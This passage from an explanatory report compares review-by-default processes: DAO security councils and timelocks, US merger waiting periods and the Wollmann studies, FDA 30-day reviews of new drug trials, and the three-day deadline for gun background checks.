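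ENS, which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, limited its security council in two ways to meet this objection. The council can cancel a proposal waiting in the two-day timelock, but it can't propose or change anything. Anyone can revoke its power after two years, under the rules that members passed in alextnetto.eth's *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council*. Without this second limit, a captured council could keep cancelling every proposal, including any to remove it.

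Giving a security council more than the power to cancel is dangerous. In April 2026 an attacker took over the administrative powers of the security council at Drift, a project on Solana, and stole about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Someone who captured a council like ENS's could stop the organisation from acting but couldn't use the council's power to move its money.

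A veto power with an expiry date can lapse before anyone renews it. The Compound community multisig's power to cancel proposals ended on 17 February 2025, but members didn't submit Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) until 26 March. Since a proposal usually takes seven days, Compound had no vetoer for about six weeks. The next term ended on 11 September, and Compound again started the renewal late, by three days. In February 2026 members approved Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026), which moved the expiry date to 2030. This makes another lapse less likely but weakens the expiry date as a check on the vetoer. ENS avoids the gap because its council keeps its power after two years until somebody revokes it.

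A council must also be reachable. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, suggested requiring four of eight signers and warned that signers might not be able to get to their wallets in an emergency. If each signer has an 80% chance of responding within the two days, independently of the others, at least four will respond about 99% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance, that falls to about 19%. Events that keep several signers away at once, such as a conference, would lower both figures.

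In 2025 Compound tried what Yakovenko had recommended to Blockworks and paid its council to be attentive. In April its members approved a six-month trial, proposed in *Formalizing the Community Multisig* (cylon, PGov and RexShinka, 2025), that paid each of the multisig's eight signers $1,500 a month for about two days' work. The signers' pay came to $72,000, compared with the $24 million at stake in Proposal 289. The plan included regular tests of whether every signer could sign quickly. In October *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025) described these as quarterly "fire drills" and asked for another year's pay. That proposal was cancelled, so it is unclear whether Compound still pays its signers. The drills test how fast signers act once somebody has raised the alarm, but not whether any of them would notice a harmful proposal on their own.

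## Why do merger waiting periods lead to review?

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. If neither agency acts, the merger goes ahead by default, as a DAO proposal does when its timelock ends, but the agencies employ people to read the filings.

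US law has long forbidden mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but officials used to learn about them from the newspapers. *How to Get Away with Merger*, by the economist Thomas Wollmann, describes how companies closed doubtful deals quietly, hoping that by the time anyone noticed, the two businesses would be too entangled to separate. After El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, according to Stapp (2019) in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Congress responded in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which created the waiting period.

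### From filing to closing

Whether companies must file depends on the value of the deal and sometimes on their own size. The minimum value rises most years and is now $134 million. The buyer and the seller usually both file, giving details of the deal, their businesses and their industry. The buyer also pays a fee, which for most of 2025 ranged from $30,000 for deals under $179.4 million to $2.39 million for deals of at least $5.555 billion, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

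Once the filings are complete, the companies must wait 30 days, or until the next working day if the period ends on a weekend. The wait is 15 days for bankruptcy sales and for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares.

Both agencies receive every filing, but only one can investigate a given deal. Their staff decide which one through a process called clearance, generally based on expertise, according to the International Competition Network (2018), an association of competition authorities. The chosen agency can then get non-public information from the companies and others in the industry.

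The FTC explains that the agency can end the first wait early, let it run out, or, before it ends, send both companies a "second request" for documents and data about their products, their markets and the likely effects of the merger. A second request extends the wait until both companies have substantially complied, and usually for another 30 days after that, so companies that answer slowly delay their own merger. *Merger Investigations* describes how staff can use this time to question third parties and analyse the evidence.

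After that the agency can drop the case, negotiate changes to the deal or ask a federal court to block it, since it can't block a merger on its own. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' plan to buy JenaValve, a developer of artificial heart valves. A court issued an injunction, and the companies dropped the deal. The FTC also sued to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but lost.

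Companies that don't file, or that merge before the wait is over, face penalties of up to $53,088 a day. In January 2025 the Antitrust Division sued KKR, an investment firm, alleging that it had altered or withheld documents in some filings and failed to make other required filings. The case is still pending, and the maximum penalty is more than $650 million.

### Does anyone read the filings?

Companies reported 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025. The agencies could have issued second requests in 1,944 of them.

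| Stage | Deals | Share of the 1,944 |
|---|---|---|
| One agency received clearance to investigate | 189 | 9.7% |
| The agency issued a second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| An agency took enforcement action | 16 | 0.8% |

The last row is approximate because some of these deals may have entered the queue the year before. The agencies also acted against two deals that companies hadn't reported under the Act. Of all 18 deals, five went to court and five ended in settlements. The companies abandoned four and, after officials raised concerns, restructured the other four.

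The FTC says that both agencies review the filings to find those that need more investigation, so an intervention rate of 0.8% doesn't mean that hardly anyone is looking. If a chain of gas stations buys a software company, staff can probably dismiss the deal quickly. Larger deals get more attention. The agencies investigated ten of the 19 worth more than $10 billion, but only seven of the 195 worth between $200 million and $300 million.

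Little is public about the screening itself. According to the legal guide *During the Initial Waiting Period*, a lawyer or compliance specialist at the FTC's Premerger Notification Office generally first examines both companies' filings together to check that the paperwork follows the rules. The agencies also carry out a preliminary antitrust review during the wait, according to an introductory guide from the FTC (2024). The annual report doesn't include how long staff spend on each filing or how many harmful mergers they miss. Outsiders can't find out by reading the filings, because the law keeps the process secret, according to the FTC's *Reporter Resources*. DAO proposals, by contrast, are all public, but nobody is obliged to read them.

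Early terminations give a rough minimum for the review rate, because someone has to decide to end a wait early, while a wait can expire without anyone acting. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2019, the agencies ended the wait early in 57% of reported deals. This figure doesn't show how carefully they looked at those deals, or whether they looked at the other 43%, which include many deals whose parties never asked for an early end.

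Better evidence comes from Wollmann's study of kidney dialysis, forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*. It covers about 4,000 changes in the ownership of dialysis centres from 1996 to 2017, about half of which companies had to report. Among the reported deals, the FTC almost never intervened when a purchase barely affected local competition, but it forced the buyer to sell the centre in nearly 90% of cases where the purchase would have left very little competition. The FTC could not have produced this pattern without reading the filings.

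Dialysis mergers may be unusually easy to review, because patients need treatment several times a week and use centres close to home. A reviewer can see from a map which centres compete. Judging whether two software companies compete is harder.

### What happened when small mergers became exempt

In 2001 an amendment raised the minimum deal value for reporting from $15 million to $50 million. The rules for which mergers were illegal stayed the same, and the agencies could still challenge a deal of any size, but they no longer received advance notice of most small ones. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Wollmann used this change to study the effect of the reporting requirement.

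He compared newly exempt deals with larger deals that companies still had to report, using data on more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. He measured investigations mainly by the agencies' clearances. Notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell by about 90%. Investigations of larger deals continued to rise and fall with the number of mergers.

A fall in investigations might not have mattered if companies had carried on as before. But mergers between competitors rose sharply among the newly exempt deals. To separate this from the ups and downs of the economy, Wollmann also counted mergers between companies in different industries, which are less likely to harm competition and so had less to fear from review. In simplified form, his estimate is:

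Extra mergers between competitors = (change in competitor mergers − change in other mergers, among newly exempt deals) − (change in competitor mergers − change in other mergers, among deals still notifiable)

The first bracket removes anything that affected all small mergers equally, such as cheaper credit for small companies. The second removes anything that made mergers between competitors more common at every size. The calculation assumes that, without the amendment, the gap between competitor mergers and other mergers would have changed by the same number for small deals as for large ones.

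The amendment led to about 324 extra mergers between competitors each year, according to Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018). The estimates barely changed when he left out deals above $150 million, which may be a poor comparison for small ones, or when he left out software companies. The amendment also raised the fees on larger deals, but by at most 0.16% of a deal's value, which is too little to explain the extra mergers.

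Before the amendment, the agencies blocked an average of only 13 mergers a year, of all sizes. Even if all 13 had been small deals between competitors that would now go through, more than 300 of the extra mergers would remain unexplained. Wollmann concludes that nearly all of the increase came from companies attempting mergers they would not have proposed before. This is an example of the "review deters" office in the first section's table, with real measurements from before and after the amendment.

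Stapp accepts that the amendment increased mergers but objects to the word "stealth", because the data don't show that the extra mergers did harm. Wollmann treated companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, but these industries are often far broader than the markets in which companies compete. Other researchers examined 80 price-fixing indictments, and in 52 of them the industry was at least 100 times as large as the apparent scope of the conspiracy. Stapp also suggests that companies may simply have welcomed the lower cost of small deals.

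His point about harm is fair, and Wollmann also makes it in the paper. The cost explanation is weaker, because companies that weren't competitors also saved the fee and the paperwork, yet their mergers didn't rise in the same way. Broad industry codes don't explain the increase either. They put many companies that don't compete into the competitor group, which would tend to hide an effect of antitrust review rather than create one.

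The dialysis study provides some of the missing evidence on harm. When an exempt purchase greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by four points from 64%. Using a model of the industry, Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits over the period for $10 million in extra agency costs. These figures exclude companies' filing costs and depend on the model's assumptions about how many mergers the threat of review would have prevented.

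### Was it the notice or the delay?

The 2001 amendment removed the notice, the documents, the fee and the wait together, so Wollmann's study can't show the effect of the wait alone. It also can't show what would happen if companies had to report small mergers but could complete them the same day, or whether a 60-day wait would work better than a 30-day one.

Two of Wollmann's other findings suggest that notice matters even without a delay. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann reports that companies became more secretive about their deals after 2001, and that mergers with no published price had risen by nearly 50% relative to the rest by the end of 2011. Many law firms also warn clients that announcing an exempt deal can alert the authorities. Companies would have little reason to hide deals if officials could do nothing once a merger was complete.

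The other finding concerns a disclosure rule that imposes no antitrust waiting period. Companies must tell their investors about acquisitions worth more than 10% of their assets. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) compared acquisitions above and below that threshold. The share that were mergers between competitors fell sharply at 10%, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Companies seem to avoid such mergers, or keep them just small enough to escape disclosure, when they expect officials to find out.

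The case for the delay rests mostly on the years before 1976, when courts often refused to break up a merged company even after the government proved that the merger was illegal, and customers suffered in the meantime. Notice allows officials to find a harmful merger, and the delay lets them challenge it while the companies are still separate. This argument is convincing, but nobody has measured the effect of the delay as Wollmann measured the effect of losing notice.

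### When filings doubled

Companies reported 3,520 deals in fiscal year 2021, more than twice the 1,637 reported in 2020, when the pandemic held numbers down, and up from 2,089 in 2019. The agencies still had the same legal powers and the same 30 days to review each deal.

In August 2021 the FTC announced that it had begun sending form letters to companies whose deals it couldn't fully investigate before the waiting period expired. Companies could still go ahead, but the FTC warned them that the investigation would stay open afterward and that it might later find the deal unlawful.

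The letters gave the FTC no new power, since it could already challenge completed mergers. The FTC used them to tell companies not to treat the end of the wait as approval. That may have made some companies hesitate, but it left the FTC with the problem the Act was meant to solve, separating companies that have already merged.

A second request would have stopped those mergers from closing, and the FTC has never needed a court's permission to send one. But a second request commits staff to a long investigation, and the FTC probably lacked the staff time.

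| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests, FTC | Second requests, Justice Department | Share of eligible deals | Waits ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,089 | 30 | 31 | 3.0% | 1,107 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 23 | 25 | 3.0% | 861 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 43 | 23 | 1.9% | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 25 | 22 | 1.6% | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 26 | 11 | 2.1% | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 30 | 29 | 3.0% | 3 |
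| 2025 | 2,006 | 20 | 21 | 2.1% | 265 |

At 2020's rate, the two agencies would have issued about 104 second requests in 2021, but they issued 66. The FTC nearly doubled its number that year but didn't sustain the increase in 2022, and the Justice Department's number hardly changed. The shortfall looks like the result of a staff shortage, though the extra deals may also have been less likely to harm competition than the usual ones.

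Workload doesn't explain everything in the table. The Justice Department issued only 11 second requests in 2023, after the surge had passed. The agencies also granted no early terminations that year, though they had granted more than a thousand in 2019, when they had more filings to read. So a drop in early terminations doesn't mean that staff have stopped reading the filings.

### How much should companies have to tell?

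Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs enough information to recognise a harmful merger. On 10 February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer form that asked for more about the deal, the companies' ownership and the markets where they compete. They argued that the previous form, nearly 50 years old, was inadequate for modern mergers. The FTC estimated that the new form more than tripled the time and expense of filing, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026).

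The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the new form. The judge found that the FTC hadn't shown the form was "necessary and appropriate" for identifying unlawful mergers. The FTC appealed, arguing that the judge had wrongly demanded an example of a harmful merger that the extra information would have prevented, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026).

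Such an example would be hard to find. If reviewers overlooked a harmful merger because the old form told them too little, they may never have learned that it was harmful. An agency could look for these cases by auditing a random sample of the mergers it allowed, which would be expensive but would produce the kind of evidence the judge wanted.

The appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal. In June 2026, when the FTC sent its annual report to Congress, the appeal was still pending and companies could use either the old form or the new one. The agencies had asked the public in March how to improve the new form, and the FTC was considering another rule regardless of the appeal's outcome. In August, Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) still advised companies to watch for a new rule.

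The second request makes this dispute less serious. The first form only has to contain enough for a reader to spot a deal that needs a closer look, because the agency can then demand much more from the few companies involved in such deals. But if the first form omits the fact that would arouse suspicion, the agency won't send a second request.

### Which features matter most?

The legal duty to notify has the strongest evidence behind it. When Congress removed it for small deals, investigations of those deals almost stopped, although everything else about the agencies stayed the same. The duty also makes the companies, who know about the deal, responsible for telling the agencies, and they face daily fines if they don't. By contrast, BarnBridge's attacker published a proposal, as the rules required, but didn't have to notify anyone in particular.

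That notice leads to review because a named agency has the job and paid staff to do it. Clearance assigns each investigation to one agency, so neither can assume that the other is handling it. Filing fees brought in $564 million in fiscal year 2025, more than the $462 million combined cost of the FTC's antitrust work and the Antitrust Division. The fees averaged about $290,000 per deal. Few organisations could spend that much on each item in a queue, but the 2021 surge in filings suggests that legal powers don't make up for a shortage of staff.

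The value of better information is harder to establish, as the FTC found in court. The power to extend the wait hasn't been tested in this way, because the agencies have had it throughout. The argument for it is that nobody can know in advance how long a difficult case will take. A wait long enough for the hardest 2% of mergers would delay the rest for months. Compound's members couldn't extend the timelock on Proposal 289, so they had to bargain instead.

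## Why does the FDA review new drug trials within 30 days?

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States also faces a 30-day wait. The sponsor, usually a company or a university researcher, sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application (IND) describing the drug, the tests on animals and the planned trial. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days of receiving it, the trial can begin. The FDA therefore has to read the application quickly or risk letting a dangerous trial start. But BarnBridge's users also stood to lose if they ignored a proposal, and they ignored it anyway, so the deadline alone can't explain why the FDA's staff read the applications.

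The rules are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way. Without a hold, the trial proceeds by default, but some trials that enrol people without their informed consent need the FDA's written authorisation first.

A trial can normally start if the FDA hasn't responded within 30 days, but a hold reverses that default. The sponsor must answer every problem the FDA has raised, and the FDA then has 30 days to reply, but the trial stays blocked if the FDA misses that deadline. A reviewer who finds a serious problem on day 29 therefore doesn't have to settle it by day 30. The FDA can impose a hold on its own authority, whereas the FTC must persuade a judge to block a merger.

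### Who reads the application?

Specialists from several fields generally read each application, and each field covers a different part. The problems in this table are adapted from FDA's *IND Application Procedures*.

| Field | What the specialists examine | A problem that could lead to a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Product quality | What the drug contains and how the sponsor makes it | The drug breaks down before the trial ends |
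| Toxicology | Tests on animals | The tests don't support the dose planned for people |
| Clinical | The plan for the trial | All the volunteers take the drug at once, although it could cause a sudden severe reaction |

If volunteers take such a drug one at a time, doctors can stop after the first bad reaction.

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. Suppose a reviewer notices on day 20 that a drug damaged the livers of animals, but the plan includes no liver tests for volunteers. The FDA can raise this with the sponsor, who adds the tests, and the trial starts on time. The FDA has said that most potential holds are resolved this way, particularly those over poor monitoring of patients. It therefore intervenes in a larger share of trials than it puts on hold.

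If the discussion fails, the director of the responsible review division, or someone acting for the director, orders the hold. They can do this by phone as long as a written explanation follows within 30 days, so the staff can use the whole review period. PharmaCyte Biotech applied on 2 September 2020 to run a trial in pancreatic cancer. It announced a hold on 2 October, 30 days later, according to Landenberger (2020), in *Study in a box*.

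The FDA can put a phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing in people, on hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators aren't qualified, or if the background document they receive about the drug is misleading. In later phases, it can also put a trial on hold if the design clearly can't answer the question being studied.

The FDA can also put a trial on hold at any stage if the application contains too little information to judge the risk, so a reviewer doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. Beanstalk's developers had no similar rule for holding unexplained proposals.

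### How often does the FDA stop a trial?

The FDA's drug centre, which handles most medicines, reviews every new application within the 30 days, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). That claim describes what the centre is supposed to do and doesn't measure how carefully reviewers read the applications.

The most detailed evidence comes from FDA staff who examined all 1,410 first-time applications that the drug centre received in the year to September 2013. The centre put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. The hold rate was similar for companies and academic researchers.

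The researchers then read the hold letters and found that 67 cited clinical problems, 60 cited product quality problems and 39 cited toxicology problems, with some letters citing more than one kind. The study's summary ranks product quality first, but product quality leads only among holds with a single kind of problem, by 35 to 34.

Few of the clinical problems involved harm people had already suffered. In five cases the sponsor had ignored a known danger of the drug or of similar drugs. In the other 62, the plan lacked adequate safeguards, such as rules for when to stop giving the drug to a patient. Some applications were incomplete, including seven that left out all or much of the manufacturing section.

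The letters are good evidence of real review, because someone has to read and understand a trial plan to see that its rules for stopping are inadequate, while a clerk with a checklist could notice a missing section. They are weaker evidence about the other 1,285 applications, because the study didn't check those for dangers that reviewers had missed.

The FDA lifted just over half of the holds (64 of 125) within a year, after a median of 111 days. Including the applications whose holds were lifted, more than 95% of the year's applications had permission to go ahead within about a year.

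Newer figures cover only some kinds of drug or count something else. An FDA analysis of 956 cancer products with applications from 2014 to 2017 found that 75, or about 8%, went on hold. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports that about a quarter of 739 applications for drugs made from plants, up to 2020, initially ended in a hold or a withdrawal. A higher rate for these drugs is what one would expect if reviewers respond to what they read, because it is harder to establish exactly what a plant extract contains. But the figure for plant drugs includes withdrawals, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8.9%.

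The total number of holds has also grown. Records the FDA released under the Freedom of Information Act show 747 holds in 2022, compared with an average of 557 a year from 2011 to 2016. Between 2014 and 2021, holds rose by 66% and applications by 43%, so holds per application rose by about 16%. These totals are far higher than the 125 in the 2013 study, so they must include many holds from outside the drug centre's first 30 days, such as those on trials already under way. They therefore can't show whether the 8.9% rate has changed.

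### Which features produce the review?

Four features could explain why the FDA reads the applications in time. Its drug centre receives only about 1,500 new ones a year, or fewer than two a week for each of its 18 review divisions. Each application has to contain the same kinds of information, so a toxicologist knows what to look for. A specific division is responsible for each one. And if the drug injures a volunteer, the FDA can't claim it had no chance to object.

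All four features of the FDA's process are plausible explanations, but no study separates their effects. Wollmann could study a change in the law, but the FDA's features have operated together, without a similar change to any one of them.

A short queue does not ensure that anyone will oppose a harmful proposal. BarnBridge's members had far fewer proposals to read than the FDA has applications, yet nobody opposed the harmful one. The FDA's queue is also longer than the number of new applications suggests. In the year of the hold study, the drug centre also dealt with nearly 9,000 older INDs that had some activity.

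A more likely explanation is that the FDA has paid staff who must read each application, because the merger agencies also have such staff and DAOs usually don't. But government agencies differ from DAOs in many other ways, including budget and legal powers, so this comparison can't show that staffing is the reason.

The evidence that accountability explains the reviews is the weakest. AP reported in January 2026 that officials who give a drug final approval can be drawn into investigations or lawsuits if problems emerge later. But that approval is for selling a drug, and somebody has to sign it. A trial can start without anyone's signature, whereas a hold needs an order made by or for a division director. An official who is afraid of blame could therefore find it easier to let the 30 days run out. The FDA can record a decision by sending a letter saying that a trial is "safe to proceed",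 but the trial can start without that letter.

Confidentiality also weakens accountability. The FDA can't publicly discuss the problems in an individual application, and the public often learns of a hold only because a company has to tell its investors. If a trial later went wrong, outsiders would struggle to find out what reviewers had noticed.

The prospect of review also changes what sponsors send. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who runs the agency's biologics centre, writes that sponsors routinely submit more data than necessary because they fear a hold. They can also ask to meet the FDA before applying. Sponsors therefore probably never submit some dangerous plans, just as companies never propose some mergers. But the extra data gives reviewers more to read in the same 30 days.

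Comparing injuries in similar early trials in Australia and the United States might show how much the FDA's review protects volunteers. In Australia, sponsors can start giving a drug to people within five or six weeks, with no regulator reviewing the study data first, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*. Researchers would have to account for the possibility that companies choose different countries for riskier drugs.

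### What did the staff cuts do to the 30-day review?

In 2025 the FDA lost many of the people who do this work. The drug centre had a net loss of 1,093 employees in the year to September, after gaining 259 the year before (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). The biologics centre, which handles gene and cell therapies among other products, lost 224.

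The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, had said that the cuts wouldn't affect drug reviewers (Fierce Biotech, *'An unwinnable situation'*). But the FDA later said it had lost one-fifth of its review staff (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). The shortage has lasted, with more than 1,000 jobs still open in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

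The April 2025 layoffs also removed project managers, who update companies on reviews and answer their questions, according to Skadden's *Mass Layoffs at FDA Could Have the Greatest Impact on Products* (2025). Losing them could especially harm a review that depends on resolving problems with the sponsor within the 30 days.

Companies soon complained of delays. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that month, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, that the FDA was missing some of its usual deadlines for telling companies what to do next and that some companies had postponed trials. In *A Letter to Senate HELP Committee Chairman Bill Cassidy*, biotech leaders described a Boston company that was trying to get a hold lifted. The toxicology reviewer who knew its drug had left the agency, and the company didn't know whether its project managers were still there.

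None of these complaints is about a missed review of a new application, and no one seems to have published how many of those reviews the staff have finished on time since the cuts.

When the FDA is slow to give advice or lift a hold, the company has to wait and has good reason to complain. If reviewers don't finish reading a new application within 30 days, the trial still starts on schedule and the company may never know. Staff shortages could therefore weaken the review without causing any visible delay, so the lack of complaints isn't reassuring.

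The number of holds wouldn't settle the question either. Rushed reviewers might overlook problems and impose fewer holds, or they might impose more, using gaps in an application to gain time. The FDA could learn more by comparing the share of new applications that every assigned specialist had finished reading by day 30, before and after the cuts.

### Starting the review before the 30 days

The FDA is now trying to review parts of some applications earlier. In September 2026 it began taking applications for a pilot programme that pairs each sponsor with an outside institution, such as a university hospital, to help prepare its IND (FDA, 2026). The sponsor can submit the IND in parts, and FDA reviewers can comment on each part before the formal application arrives. The 30-day window still applies, and only the FDA can impose a hold.

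The FDA's expedited IND pilot gives a toxicologist more time with the animal data, but it may also mean more rounds of comments. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (2026) raises the question of whether the extra contact will save work for an agency short of reviewers or only change when that work has to be done.

Even if the pilot shortens the review, it may not speed up trials much. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, told BioSpace in *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that the agency isn't the main source of delay in early trials. She blames slow preparations at hospitals and other trial sites, and the ethics committees that must also review each trial.

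The FDA hopes that better applications will lead to fewer holds. But holds could also fall because reviewers trust the outside institution's advice and read less carefully. The agency could check for this by having some reviewers assess an application without seeing that advice.

The pilot is also too small for the number of holds to show much. The FDA expects to choose eight to ten pairs by 18 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026). If ten sponsors applied in the ordinary way, each with the 8.9% chance of a hold found in 2013, there would be a 39% chance of no holds (0.911¹⁰ ≈ 0.39).

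## What happens when time runs out before the review is done?

When the FDA's reviewers can't settle a problem within 30 days, the agency can put a clinical trial on hold. But federal law lets the FBI examiners who check gun buyers delay most sales for only three business days. After that, the dealer may hand over the gun even if the examiners are still waiting for a court to send a record.

The rule comes from the Brady Act of 1993, which requires licensed dealers to request a background check before a sale. The FBI, or in some states a local agency, searches three databases for anything that bars the buyer from having a gun, such as a felony conviction. It then tells the dealer to proceed, denies the sale, or answers "delayed", which means someone has to look further, as the Justice Department explains in the Federal Register (2024). More than 90% of checks produce an answer within minutes,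 according to Giffords, a gun-control group, but about 4% take longer than three business days.

### The Charleston sale

On Saturday 11 April 2015, Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in West Columbia, South Carolina. An FBI examiner took up the case on Monday and found that police had arrested him in March on a felony drug charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI’s lapse on Dylann Roof’s gun purchase renews calls for stricter controls* (2015). No court had convicted him, so the arrest didn't automatically bar the sale. James Comey, then the FBI's director, said the examiner would have denied the purchase if she had seen the police report, according to the Flathead Beacon's *FBI*. She never saw the report, and the dealer completed the sale when the three days ran out. On 17 June Roof used the gun to kill nine people at a church in Charleston.

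Gun-control groups call the three-day rule the "Charleston loophole", but the Charleston case is a better argument for changing the default than for adding days. The FBI can keep working on a late check for up to 90 days, yet it apparently didn't establish that Roof was barred until after the attack, according to the Congressional Research Service. The attack came 67 days after he tried to buy the gun. At that pace, even a two-month deadline would have passed without an answer, whereas a rule that blocked the sale until the FBI approved it would have prevented it. A longer deadline might still have helped a little, because the examiner might have searched harder if her answer could still have stopped the sale.

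### How many guns reach barred buyers?

Checks usually run late because the FBI is waiting for information from someone else. According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), the information may not exist, or the agency holding it may answer late or not at all. Federal agencies can be slow too. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that slow and insufficient answers from the Department of Homeland Security were creating a risk of wrongful sales. The FBI told America's 1st Freedom (*Is The Background Check System Overwhelmed?*) that it moved all its background-check staff onto processing checks during one surge in gun sales. That clears the FBI's own queue but doesn't make outside agencies, such as county courts, reply any faster.

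In 2019 the FBI missed the deadline on 261,312 background checks, according to Giffords' *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020). Over the next two years it missed the deadline on 1,002,274, or 4.2% of the total, according to NBC News' *The FBI didn’t finish over 1 million gun background checks in time*. It eventually completed about a quarter of those and found that 11,564 people had bought guns they weren't allowed to have.

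That is about 4.6% of the late checks it completed. If the same share of the roughly 750,000 other buyers were barred and got their guns, that would add about 35,000 such sales. The true number could be much higher or lower, because unfinished checks may differ from finished ones. Nobody can find out now, because the FBI has to destroy most of the information on an unresolved check within 90 days.

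*Fast Facts* (2021), from the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, gives a far more reassuring figure, claiming that only 0.7% of delayed transactions are never resolved. NSSF seems to have mistaken a share of all checks for a share of delayed ones. The same document implies that there were roughly 29 million checks in 2019, and 0.7% of those is about 200,000, or around three-quarters of the checks that missed the deadline that year. Everytown Research, another gun-control group, likewise found that the FBI resolved only about a quarter of late checks between 2015 and 2019.

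When the FBI learns too late that a buyer was barred, it refers the case to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), whose agents must try to get the gun back. The FBI made 2,898 such referrals in 2019, more than 6,300 in 2020, 4,112 in 2022 and 3,139 in 2023. The fall since 2020 is hard to interpret because the number depends on how many late checks the FBI finishes, and in 2022 it reported no outcome for almost 78% of them.

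Giffords reports that in 2022 delayed checks were more than four times as likely as ordinary ones to involve a barred buyer. Domestic violence cases are a common reason for delay. A minor assault conviction bars someone from owning a gun if the victim was a partner or relative, but the record often doesn't mention the relationship, so an examiner has to ask the court or the police. Between 2006 and 2015, nearly a third of the denials for such convictions took longer than three business days. The sales that go ahead at the deadline therefore involve an unusually high share of dangerous buyers. For 2,519 sales to barred people, the FBI took an average of 25 business days to discover the mistake.

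### The case for the deadline

Most people whose checks run late are eligible to buy a gun. NRA-ILA (2019), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects to news coverage that counts only the late checks. Without a deadline, the FBI could stop someone from exercising a constitutional right by never answering. The FBI also makes mistakes. In 2023 it received 22,615 challenges from people it had denied and overturned 28% of those denials, often because fingerprints showed that the criminal record belonged to somebody else. An eligible buyer who never got an answer would have no denial to challenge.

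Dealers don't have to sell when the three days are up. Walmart, for example, waits until the buyer has passed the check. This leaves the decision to the dealer, who, unlike the FBI, doesn't see what caused the delay, and who loses a sale by waiting.

Several states have changed the rule. Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Utah block a sale until the check clears, and Delaware adopted a 25-day limit after the Charleston attack. Tennessee allows 15 days if the buyer faces a charge that could bar them from buying and the outcome is unknown. Tennessee's rule fits Roof's case better than a general extension because it gives extra time to cases with an unresolved charge, but the 15 days would still have run out long before the attack.

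### More time, and someone to ask

In 2022 Congress added a longer check for gun buyers under 21. Besides searching its usual databases, the FBI must contact the state's juvenile justice agency, the state custodian of mental health records and the police where the buyer lives. According to the Justice Department, if the FBI finds a possibly disqualifying juvenile record within three business days, it can extend the delay to ten. If it finds nothing, the sale can go ahead after three.

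The Trace (2023), a news site that covers guns, reported that the FBI had run 116,349 of these checks and denied 1,100 sales by July 2023. About 253 of those denials depended on the new inquiries. The Justice Department later counted more than 500 such denials in just over 200,000 checks, and Giffords put the total at nearly 900 by September 2024.

The new inquiries stopped roughly one sale in every 400 to 460. More time alone wouldn't have stopped those sales, because the FBI's usual databases didn't contain the information. But the totals don't separate denials in the first three days from those in the following week, so they are much better evidence for asking the right people than for the longer delay. They also don't measure the burden on the hundreds of other young buyers checked for each denial.

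The law gives the FBI a clear task, but states don't have to help. NRA-ILA (2024) points out that the federal government can't compel them to take part, under the Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *Printz v. United States*, and that many of the agencies asked lack the means to answer quickly. Delivering the requests also takes some care. In a notice to local police, the FBI asks agencies that receive them on a police computer terminal to switch to email if they can.

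If nobody answers, the sale proceeds by default. In December 2024 the Justice Department proposed a new reply for these cases, telling the dealer that the FBI knows of nothing that would bar the buyer but that at least one agency hasn't responded or can't. The dealer could still make the sale, but the reply would distinguish an incomplete check from a clean one and let the FBI count how often agencies fail to respond.

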